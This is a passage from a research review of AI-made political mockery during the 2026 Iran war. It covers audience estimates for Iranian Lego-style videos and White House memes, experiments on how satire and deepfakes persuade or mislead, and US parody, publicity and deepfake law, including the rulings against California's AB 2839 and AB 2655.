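*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026), the Clemson study, described accounts tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and run by people pretending to live in places such as Texas, Chile and Scotland. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the study reported 59,403 original posts, thousands of reposts and "potentially" millions of users reached. The study came out on 11 March, twelve days before the end of the period that Cyabra covered, so the total for that whole period can't be Clemson's.

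Most of the 145 million views Cyabra counted were of material other than Lego satire. Cyabra describes deepfakes of attacks that never happened, weeping American soldiers and rows of flag-draped coffins. TikTok accounted for 72% of the views. Cyabra says the campaign reached the total in "under two weeks", although its two investigations covered more than three weeks.

### Two billion impressions

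White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt told NBC News that the administration's war videos had generated over 2 billion impressions in a few days. According to The Daily Beast, another official told Politico that the videos had reached 3 billion impressions in four days. IBTimes UK repeated Leavitt's figure under a headline about AI propaganda and "new research". But her figure is the administration's own, with no outside audit, and the videos mostly splice real strike footage with video games, films and sport.

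Outsiders can check the view counts of individual posts. PBS reported that one montage of film clips, "Justice the American Way", had passed 64 million views on X in two weeks. Reaching 2 billion would take about 31 equally popular videos. The total could still be right if it includes views from several platforms and many reposts, but the White House gave no breakdown.

A breakdown of the audience would matter even if the total number of impressions were exact. Experts quoted in Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026), a republished Reuters report, thought the campaign was aimed mainly at young men. Two billion impressions could include many young men or a smaller number who saw the clips repeatedly, along with journalists and angry opponents.

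### Campaigns that spread and campaigns that nobody saw

View totals are hard to compare across platforms, so some investigators ask how far a campaign travelled from where it started. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorted influence operations into six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
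3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside social media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Brookings, the think tank that published the scale, points out that it is useful because investigators can apply it as soon as they find an operation. They don't have to measure whether the operation changed anyone's behavior.

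OpenAI put the "Tech and Tariffs" cartoons of Trump in Category One because they stayed on X and most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. Explosive Media's videos are at least in Category Four because they spread across several platforms and countries, and the BBC, CNN and The New York Times covered them. Both campaigns used AI to mock Trump, so neither their subject nor their use of AI explains the difference in reach.

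The Lego-style videos arguably belong in a higher category. In October 2026 one of them praised Charlie Angus, a former Canadian member of parliament. In *The Day I Became a LEGO Hero*, Angus (2026) showed his Lego likeness and quoted the lyrics about him to a newsletter audience of nearly 80,000. That looks like Category Five, but he identified the makers only as "the Iranian LEGO crew", and copycats are common, so the video may be a copycat's. The Jerusalem Post reported that Explosive Media had released videos depicting threats to the commentator Laura Loomer and other pro-Israel figures. If threats depicted with toy figures count as a call for violence, the operation reaches Category Six.

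A video calling for violence would be in Category Six even if only ten people had watched it, so the top of the scale measures seriousness as much as reach. The scale also works badly for posts by a president or an embassy during a war, because reporters follow those accounts closely and may cover a joke that ordinary users would have ignored.

A low category doesn't always mean failure either. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns meant to go viral but misses those that don't need a large audience. It cites a service that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, whose fake personas promoted political narratives for clients. For such an operation, winning the trust of a small community can matter more than a million views. Nothing suggests that the makers of the tariff cartoons had such a plan, since they ordered short comments in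 bulk.

### An ordinary week of AI images

Nearly all the figures above come from content that had already found an audience. Livernoche and colleagues instead collected every image post they could in the week of Canada's 2025 election, 187,778 in total. On X they searched for election keywords and left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

The detector flagged 5.9% of images overall as AI-generated, and 7.9% of those on X. These figures are probably slight undercounts. In a test set, the detector missed about 22% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged just under 1% of the real ones. Correcting for both errors would raise the overall share to about 6.6%.

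Six months later, posts with AI images had only 0.5% of the sample's views on X, and the average post with one had about a sixteenth as many views as the average post in the sample. Most of the accounts that posted many AI images had modest followings, which may explain part of the gap. Among the political images, attacks on people and groups were mostly among the least viewed.

The study gives no separate figure for satire. The language model that sorted the images had a "benign" category, which included satirical political content, and a "defamatory" one, which included mockery of individuals. A cartoon of a party leader as a crying toddler could have been put in either. The sample also leaves out video, comes from one peaceful country and predates the newest generators. Even so, it is the best available evidence of how many people usually see a political AI image, which is hardly any.

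### What views cannot show

A view is weak evidence of attention, because someone who scrolls past the embassy's song may count the same as someone who plays it to the end and sends it to friends. Likes and comments take more effort, but people can fake them.

Operators can also buy or automate some of their reach. All the Verified4War accounts and nearly two-thirds of those in BRICS4CLICKS had paid for X's Premium subscription. ISD's analysts repeatedly found posts from both networks in X's algorithmic feed. In each network, more than 80% of the accounts' reposts were of posts from the same network, and ISD thought the operators had probably inflated their popularity. Cyabra found one account that posted seven videos within a minute. Fake accounts then filled the videos with comments so that the algorithm would promote them. We can't tell from these findings how many of the views were real.

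The war itself also attracted viewers. Verified4War, which posted mainly sensational war claims and clickbait, averaged about 185,000 views per post in its first month, roughly eight times the figure for Iran's officials. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and some views may be fake, but it shows that an account could reach a very large audience in March 2026 without being funny. The war was also unpopular in the United States and abroad, which RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, thought gave the Iranian videos "fertile ground", and the same jokes might have found little audience a year earlier.

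Researchers also tend to study hits because they notice them more easily. ISD found its first accounts in its analysts' recommended feeds, a method that favours accounts X is already promoting. OpenAI found the tariff cartoons through the ChatGPT accounts that requested them, so it could detect them even though they flopped. Explosive Media's early Farsi videos flopped too. Without a count of all the failures, nobody can say what share of state mockery succeeds.

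These gaps matter most for the boldest claim in the research. Sikora and Bodnar write that the surge in engagement "suggests" that Iran's diplomats have changed the country's image from a repressive theocracy to a witty underdog, which they call arguably Iran's most notable win in the war. They also argue that the war alone cannot explain the accounts' growth, and the rise in followers at Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe supports this. But more attention doesn't necessarily mean a better reputation, and the study includes no survey of opinion. It also doesn't compare Iran's accounts with those of other governments in the war, or Iran's joking embassies with any that stayed formal.

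A like on a video of Trump falling into a fiery pit may show only that the viewer dislikes Trump or the war. Comments might have revealed more about what people thought of Iran, but the authors report only the number of comments, which barely rose per post. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can establish influence only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done anyway. For Iran's image, that could mean showing the jokes to some people but not to other, similar people, then asking both groups about the country.

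Angus is only one viewer, but his essay shows that someone can enjoy the videos without approving of Iran's government. He found them "hilariously transgressive" and accepted congratulations for appearing in one, but in the same essay he called the government a "brutal" theocracy.

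## Does mocking content change minds or fool viewers?

Experiments give only limited evidence that satire changes political opinions. Realistic fake videos are a clearer danger. Several experiments found that they hurt a politician's reputation, sometimes even when viewers doubted them. No published experiment seems to have tested Iran's Lego-style videos or the White House's memes, so any estimate of their effect has to come from studies of other material.

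Persuasion and misperception can each happen without the other. A cartoon of a crying toddler may lower a viewer's opinion of tariffs even though the viewer knows it is a cartoon. Another viewer may believe an invented quotation from a senator they already disliked without disliking the senator any more than before.

### Why a joke might persuade

People who are enjoying a joke, or working out what it means, have less attention left for arguing against its message. But they may also dismiss the message because it is only a joke, which psychologists call discounting. In two experiments published in 2007, Robin Nabi and colleagues found that funny messages about social issues prompted less counter-arguing than serious ones but more discounting.

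The discount may wear off. In a "sleeper effect", people forget why they dismissed a message sooner than they forget the message itself, so it grows more persuasive with time. Nabi and colleagues also found some evidence of this. If it also happens with propaganda, an embassy's name on a cartoon would make viewers wary only as long as they remembered the name.

### Tests of satirical news

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 70 studies with 22,969 participants, *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022). Satirical news put people in a better mood than regular news with similar content, but people also discounted satire more. They learned more from satire than from messages with no relevant information, but no more than from regular news. The pooled evidence that satire persuades was limited.

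Satire's persuasive effect was stronger for Republicans than for other voters, for television than for online or print satire, and for satire aimed at people or groups than for satire with other targets. These differences don't clearly predict the effect of a Lego-style clip of Trump, which is online but targets a person. Satire was also more persuasive in student samples, so studies of students probably overstate its effect on everyone else.

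A weak average effect could mean that satire does not change attitudes, or that it has opposing effects that cancel out. In six experiments with 3,139 people, *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (Droog and Burgers, 2024) found that what people thought about the message and how it made them feel influenced their attitudes in opposite directions, cancelling out. *Cognitive, emotional and excitative responses to satirical news*, a laboratory study that also took physiological measurements, found that feelings mattered more than thoughts. Participants watched three satirical or three regular news videos on the same topics, and only their positive emotions linked the satire to their attitudes. If opposing reactions do cancel out, some clips will persuade and others will backfire, and an average near zero will poorly predict the effect of a given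 clip.

Satire can correct false beliefs well when it conveys a fact. In a study of 849 people, Boukes and Hameleers tested factual and satirical fact-checks of false claims about crime rates. Both lowered agreement with the false claims equally. The factual version worked best on people who already agreed with it, while the satirical one worked whether or not people already agreed. But the satirical version also increased hostility between political camps among people who agreed with it.

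### The nearest test of foreign propaganda

The closest thing to a test of the Iranian videos is a study about China that doesn't cover satire. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some people's feeds included real videos by pro-China influencers, some included videos from Chinese state media, and the rest had neither. Four in five participants could skip any video, as on the real app.

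Each extra minute of the influencers' videos made people like China more, by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of state media made them like it less, by about 0.05 points. Neither kind of video changed people's willingness to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen massacre.

The state videos that most damaged China's image criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. The most successful influencer videos generally admired China's modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. This is a reason to doubt Sikora and Bodnar's suggestion that trolling Trump has made Iran look better. But a foreign ministry video complaining about tariffs is not satire, and Iran's embassies may care less about being liked than about turning Americans against the war, an effect the experiment didn't measure. The experiment also measured responses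 immediately after the videos, so it could not have detected a sleeper effect. And it told participants beforehand that they might see Chinese government content, while TikTok users get no such warning.

Research on chatbots is a worse guide, although it reports some large effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by one. A clip is more like the written message because it can't answer a viewer's objections.

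### Satire that people believe

*Too many people think satirical news is real* (R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, Ohio State University, 2019) describes six months of surveys covering 120 falsehoods. Every two weeks, the researchers picked ten of the most shared false political stories on social media, some satirical and some meant to deceive. They asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans whether claims based on those stories were true.

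Twenty-three of these falsehoods came from The Babylon Bee, a conservative-leaning satirical site. At least 15% of Republicans said that eight of the 23 were "definitely true", including one based on made-up quotations from the congresswoman Ilhan Omar. Democrats were more often fooled by The Onion, the source of nine. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, then a White House counselor, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

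These are large numbers for people who say they are certain, but they don't show that satire fooled them all. The survey gave respondents only the claim, without the site's name or the rest of the joke. Some may never have seen the article and just thought the claim sounded like something Omar or Conway would say. The researchers also chose the most shared stories, and a plausible story probably spreads more easily than an absurd one.

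Much of the confusion came from the format, because The Onion and The Babylon Bee imitate news articles and readers have to know the subject and notice the exaggeration. A plastic Trump with his trousers on fire doesn't look like news. The closest visual equivalent of an Onion headline is a realistic clip of a politician saying something slightly worse than usual.

### Does realistic video make it worse?

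Viewers are bad at spotting realistic fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a 2023 experiment, researchers showed people five videos and warned them that at least one was a deepfake. Just 21.6% chose only the fake, and nearly half chose more than one video.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which viewers found an educational video about viruses less credible when it had a deepfaked face or voice. The deepfakes had visible glitches, which are much rarer in newer video, so viewers are losing a useful clue that a video is fake.

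Researchers still disagree about whether fake videos do more harm than fake articles. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Among 2,085 participants, the videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation and affected voting intentions, but text-only fakes did not. Videos made with ordinary editing tools were as harmful as deepfakes, so AI may matter mainly because it makes such videos cheap and easy to produce. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage.

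Other experiments found no advantage for video. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on one suggesting that homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may do no better than plain text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) presented the same kind of international relations scenario as an AI-generated video, as long text with or without AI images, and as a short text. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the video didn't produce the strongest emotional reactions. Dan's result may differ because the fakes were about personal scandals. Footage of a politician taking a bribe looks like evidence, but a video of someone explaining a foreign crisis adds little to the words.

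In a Utah Valley University study, researchers showed 632 people a real or an AI-made video arguing for or against a fictional ballot measure, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. The AI versions were just as persuasive. This suggests that a generated speaker can deliver an argument as well as a human, but it doesn't show that being deceived about the speaker harmed viewers.

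More worryingly, people don't have to believe a fake for it to affect them. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 participants, people rated a deepfake of a politician low on credibility, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician. PsyPost also covered a study of more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in 2021, in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. The American video made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol.

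These experiments suggest that the White House's sombrero video, in which a deepfaked Chuck Schumer insults his own party, could have hurt Schumer's reputation even though it was arguably not meant to be taken for a real speech. Unlike the fakes in the experiments, however, the video was presented as a joke and set to mariachi music.

Many fakes that circulate outside the laboratory probably do little harm. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 fact-checks of content that AI had made or might have made. They judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim, and that the other 41% had real potential for harm. They also found that virality was a limited guide to potential harm. These are expert judgements based on a risk model, not measurements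 of how the items affected viewers.

### Labels and warnings

Viewers respond quite differently to labels that mark content as a joke, as AI-generated, or as false.

Labels that say "satire" seem to work. Garrett and colleagues compared ways of flagging false posts and found this label "uniquely effective". People who saw it were less likely to believe or share the story, thought less of its source, and appreciated the warning.

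A label that says only "AI-generated" does much less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written arguments about policies, which moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and found no evidence that the label changed this effect. The readers' response was reasonable, since an argument for a policy isn't wrong just because a machine wrote it.

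A warning that a video is fake should have a stronger effect, because a fake confession is no evidence of guilt. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, a fictional local official called John Carter seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The researchers then asked participants whether the person was guilty and why. The table gives the share who said the person was guilty because of what they saw in the video.

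| Video | No warning | Warned that deepfakes exist | Warned that this video was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, fake (experiment 1) | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| Official, fake (experiment 2) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real (experiment 2) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, fake (experiment 3) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real (experiment 3) | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

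When noise hid the official's confession, only 10% to 12% of viewers found him guilty on the basis of the video. So the specific warning reduced the fake's influence considerably but left about half of viewers relying on it. Some of them had not believed the warning, but among people who agreed that the video was fake, 45% to 54% still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

The set-up may exaggerate this striking result. John Carter doesn't exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him except that someone had made a video of him confessing, so they could reasonably have guessed that he was supposed to be guilty in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation. Some groups were also small. In the second experiment, only 34 people saw the fake official with a specific warning.

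*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample. In the first experiment, 1,250 British participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. A specific warning made people much less sure of his guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than people who had seen no video did. The politician was again fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky were among the authors, so this isn't a fully independent check. The warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", which gave participants some reason not to ignore the video completely.

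Warnings can also make people doubt real videos. In the second of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, telling people that a real confession was fake cut the share who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by calling the footage a deepfake. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered guilt ratings for the real video, and didn't make people more likely to identify the fake one.

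None of this helps much with an obvious cartoon. Brandt (2026), who used to run the US government's centre for tracking foreign influence, argues in *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back* that "context labels don't neutralize a punchline". The argument isn't based on an experiment, but it fits the experiments above. Viewers of a Lego-style Trump already know it is animated, so an AI label would add nothing relevant to the joke. Naming a government sponsor might add something relevant, but the label experiments didn't test that.

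### New audiences, or people who already agree?

Some observers think mockery matters more than its effect per view suggests, because of who sees it. In The African Mirror's *Iran's AI memes are reaching people who don't follow the news*, Adam North of the University of Manchester calls the Lego-style videos "Trojan horses". North argues that a press conference reaches people who already follow the war, while a rap video also reaches people who would never watch a press conference. These viewers may have weaker opinions and less knowledge to argue back with, so a video could shift their views more.

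North offers no data on who watched or what they thought afterwards. An experiment on satirical memes only partly supports the Trojan horse idea. Chmel, Savin and Delli Carpini found that people paid more attention to political news when it came with a satirical meme, but the effect was greater for people already interested in politics than for the less interested people a Trojan horse is meant to reach. A rap song that never looks like news might reach that second group better.

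The opposite view is that people mostly enjoy and share jokes that express what they already think. One viewer quoted by Word in Black felt "conflicted" about liking a Lego-style video that was obviously propaganda but expressed their feelings about the Trump administration. Research on mocking adverts and health messages is consistent with this view. In the University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026), people who identified with a message found it funniest, and those who distanced themselves from it found it least funny. People who saw the humour also reacted more favourably to the message, possibly because the joke won them over or because they already agreed.

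Jokes may still affect an audience that already agrees with them, because a study of chatbots suggests that getting people to act is largely separate from changing their attitudes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

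Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A cartoon could likewise prompt people who hate the war to donate, protest or vote without changing anyone's mind, and one that makes people dislike Trump a little more may not lead them to do anything.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied chatbot conversations rather than satire, so their result is only a reason for caution about the satire experiments, which mostly measured attitudes. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average, with paid participants. The correlations compare only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between attitudes and behaviour.

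### What a tiny effect would add up to

People who worry about state mockery often argue that even a tiny effect matters when the audience is huge. Explosive Media's videos, for example, had at least 83 million views in March 2026. If one viewer in a thousand changed their mind about the war, that could be many people, but this rate is invented, and no experiment supports it or rules it out.

| | Generous | Cautious |
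|---|---|---|
| Views | 83 million | 83 million |
| Videos watched per person | 1 | 5 |
| People | 83 million | 16.6 million |
| Share who paid attention | All | Half |
| Minds changed, at one in a thousand | 83,000 | 8,300 |
| Share still changed after a month | All | 40% |
| Lasting changes | 83,000 | About 3,300 |

The generous estimate is 25 times the cautious one, though both use the same view count and the same effect. The 40% figure comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. The effect of a short clip may fade faster, or it may grow over time (a sleeper effect).

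Even 83,000 people would matter little if they were scattered across dozens of countries, but a few thousand could matter a great deal in a very close election. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If the videos annoyed one viewer in a thousand into supporting the war, as Chinese state media annoyed some Americans, the net effect would be zero.

An ordinary experiment couldn't settle the matter. To detect a change of one person in a thousand on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, researchers would need nearly four million people who had watched the videos and the same number who had not. Incerti and colleagues had 8,600 participants in total.

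## What does United States law protect when someone mocks a politician?

American law protects almost all mockery of politicians, including jokes that are crude, cruel or unfair, and it makes no exception for jokes made with AI. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing speech unless the speech falls into a narrow category such as defamation or fraud. Satirists can still lose lawsuits, for instance if they pass off an invention as fact or copy someone else's work. The Washington Times (2026), citing the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that more than half of the states have tried to limit election deepfakes by law. Federal judges have blocked or struck down several of these laws.

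### Ridicule that nobody takes for fact

The leading case began in November 1983, when the pornographic magazine *Hustler* parodied a Campari advertising campaign in which celebrities talked about their "first time" with the drink. In the parody, the Baptist minister and conservative activist Jerry Falwell describes his first time as drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. The parody carried a small-print disclaimer that it should not be taken seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have thought the advert described real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

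The Supreme Court threw out the award in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), without dissent. It held that public figures can't recover damages for distress over such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice". Falwell had argued that the advert was too outrageous to deserve protection. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that outrageousness is subjective, so jurors would end up punishing views and tastes they disliked. He described a long tradition of harsh political cartoons, including one that showed George Washington as an ass. Rehnquist admitted that the *Hustler* advert was inferior to these cartoons and that public debate might lose little without it, but he doubted that judges could find a principled way to distinguish the advert from the cartoons.

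A cartoon of the president as a crying toddler is therefore protected, whether or not it makes a point about tariffs. The test does not use Declercq's distinction between satire and jokes that merely amuse.

An unrealistic style isn't a complete defence, however, because a drawing can make a factual claim, as in the cartoon of the Philippine president taking drugs. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to exempt opinions that imply false facts from defamation law. An American court would ask what a reasonable viewer would take the cartoon to claim, and it could find that a Lego-style video makes a false factual claim too.

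### When a joke could pass for fact

Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness means publishing despite serious doubts about the statement's truth. Actual malice does not mean spite. The official must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

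This rule protects a journalist who makes an honest mistake, but it fits satire badly because satirists know that their quotations are invented. If that knowledge alone counted as actual malice, they would lose whenever a court found that a reasonable person could have believed the joke.

The Texas Supreme Court addressed this problem in *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004). A Dallas newspaper had published a made-up story in which a real judge jailed a six-year-old for writing a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Some readers believed it, and the judge and a real prosecutor named in the story sued. The court held that some readers' confusion didn't settle what a reasonable reader would think. It also asked whether the newspaper knew, or recklessly ignored, that reasonable readers would take the story as fact, and it ruled for the newspaper. Other states' courts don't have to follow this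 decision, but it is a sensible way to apply *Sullivan* to a joke.

Someone who posts a realistic clip of a senator confessing to a bribe, hoping that people will believe it, has little protection under either test. The sombrero video, with its deepfaked Chuck Schumer, is harder to classify. The Supreme Court recognised in *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991) that invented quotations can be defamatory if they hurt the reputation of the person quoted. A court would have to look at the whole video, and perhaps at where it appeared.

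### Borrowing a song, a bottle or a toy

Even when a politician has no claim over a joke, the owner of a song or character used in it may have a copyright claim. The usual defence is fair use. Courts decide whether copying was fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market.

The rap group 2 Live Crew rewrote Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" with coarse lyrics that mocked the innocence of the original. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a parody sold for profit could be fair use and sent the case back to the lower courts. Justice David Souter explained that a parody has to copy some of the work it ridicules, or nobody would recognise the target. A satirist who mocks something else can usually make the point without that particular work, and so needs a better reason for copying it.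 Fair use also depends on harm to the copyright owner's market, and an unlicensed parody is unlikely to deprive owners of a fee because they seldom license ridicule of their own work.

Three years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this distinction to *The Cat NOT in the Hat!*, a Dr. Seuss-style book about O.J. Simpson's murder trial. The book made fun of the trial but not of Dr. Seuss, so the court rejected the fair use defense and upheld an order blocking publication.

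Trademark law is mainly about whether buyers will be confused over who made a product. *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023) concerned "Bad Spaniels", a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle and covered in jokes about dog mess. The toy's maker relied on a test that lower courts use to protect films, songs and other expressive works that mention a brand. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this test doesn't apply when a company uses someone else's mark as a brand for its own goods.

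The joke still counted, but only as part of the ordinary test for confusion. It could help the toymaker there because people rarely expect a company to sell a product that ridicules it. In 2025 a trial judge found that the toy was unlikely to confuse buyers, but ruled for Jack Daniel's because the toy tarnished the whiskey's reputation.

A Lego-style video of Trump copies Lego's designs to mock a president, so its defense is weaker under Souter's distinction. The makers could say that the toys present war as a game, but that is a comment on the war and not on Lego. Their better arguments would be that copyright doesn't protect a general style and that the video won't replace anyone's toys. But a court would look at how closely the figures copied Lego's own minifigure, over which the company has sued rival toymakers. Lego also licenses its figures for films, so it has a real market to defend.

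Makers who publish under their own name, as Explosive Media does, have a stronger trademark defense than the toy company had. They would lose much of that advantage if they sold Trump figures under a name that played on Lego's. The "Blockade" song has the same copyright problem as the videos because it rewrites "Voyage, voyage" to mock Trump and apparently not the song itself.

### A politician's face

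Most states also recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. Its main purpose is to stop advertisers from using celebrities without permission. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the game-show host Vanna White sued over an advert that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim and rejected Samsung's parody defence because the point of the joke was to sell video recorders.

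The exceptions cover most political satire. California's statute, for instance, exempts uses in news, public affairs and political campaigns. California courts also protect works that transform a likeness into something new. Lifelike drawings of the Three Stooges on T-shirts failed that test in 2001, but comic-book villains drawn as half-worm versions of the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter passed it in 2003. Satire can still be protected when it is sold. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for a company that sold trading cards with caricatures of baseball players.

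A depiction of a president as a toddler easily counts as transformed, but a realistic deepfake may not. In a 2013 case, the Ninth Circuit let a college quarterback pursue a claim against a video game maker that had recreated him playing football. A deepfake of a politician giving an ordinary speech resembles that game, though the person who made the deepfake could argue that it is political commentary, which the game was not.

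### California's two deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a fake Kamala Harris campaign advert in which an AI copy of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two bills on election deepfakes that September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The Babylon Bee and other plaintiffs later joined the litigation.

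The first law, AB 2839, restricted "materially deceptive" election content, which it defined as media intentionally created or altered digitally so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The law covered fakes of candidates that were likely to harm their reputation or chances of winning, and fakes about officials or voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in an election. It applied to adverts in the 120 days before a vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

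Satire that met the definition was legal only if it carried a notice that someone had manipulated it "for purposes of satire or parody". The law also set a minimum size for the notice's text. Anyone who received an unlabelled fake could sue and seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it.

Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and issued a final ruling against it on 29 August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) explains that the law treated speech differently according to its subject, speaker and message. For example, a fake that hurt a candidate could be illegal, but an equally false one that helped the candidate was not. Mendez therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive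 means.

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found that the state hadn't seriously explored narrower measures, such as banning false statements about when and where to vote, letting only the harmed candidates sue, fact-checking, or public education. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with warnings give some reason to doubt that fact-checking is enough, but strict scrutiny required California to prove that the alternatives would fail, which it hadn't done.

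California's best argument was that the law covered only content that could pass for an authentic record. It would not apply to a cartoon or an obvious spoof, and it would require only a label on believable satire. The state said the law didn't cover the plaintiffs' humorous videos.

Mendez replied that ordinary people had mistaken some of those videos for real ones, and that the law didn't require anyone to have been fooled. California had said earlier that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, but when Mendez asked in court whether the law covered the video, the state's lawyer took no position. Mendez treated this as evidence that the law was too vague for people to follow.

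Part of this answer is weak, because the fact that some viewers were fooled doesn't prove that a reasonable person would be. The Texas court drew that distinction in *Isaacks*. Mendez also wrote that much digital parody would violate the law, but a plastic Trump doesn't look like an authentic record.

His stronger point holds even if California was right about what the law covered. The Supreme Court has held that a lie doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because the speaker knows it is false. Defamation and fraud involve actual harm, but AB 2839 required only that harm was reasonably likely. California also wanted to penalise convincing fakes that might damage a candidate's "electoral prospects" without defaming anyone, which is more than *Hustler* allows.

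The labelling requirement failed as well. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) had defended it as constitutional, but Mendez found that the required text would fill the whole screen in many videos and that a compulsory notice "would kill the joke". Removing the size rule wouldn't have saved the requirement, because if only the labelling duty survived, satirists would have to label their work while malicious fakes needed no label. Garrett and colleagues' finding that "satire" labels help readers doesn't contradict the ruling, since a label can be useful even if the government can't require it.

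The order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 only against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and the third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert, and other courts don't have to follow it. The ruling did not cover a separate California law that requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their adverts.

The second law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Mendez ruled against it earlier in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The law conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which a website isn't treated as the publisher of what its users post. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so Mendez could strike down AB 2655 without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment.

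California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025 (No. 25-6138). It filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the other side answered on 11 March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's summary of that answer discusses only AB 2655, so the appeal may not revive the satire law even if California wins. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

### Other states

| State | What the law restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
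|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Believable fakes in election adverts, unless labelled | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Minnesota | Knowingly sharing realistic fakes to hurt a candidate or influence an election | In force, with two challenges unresolved |
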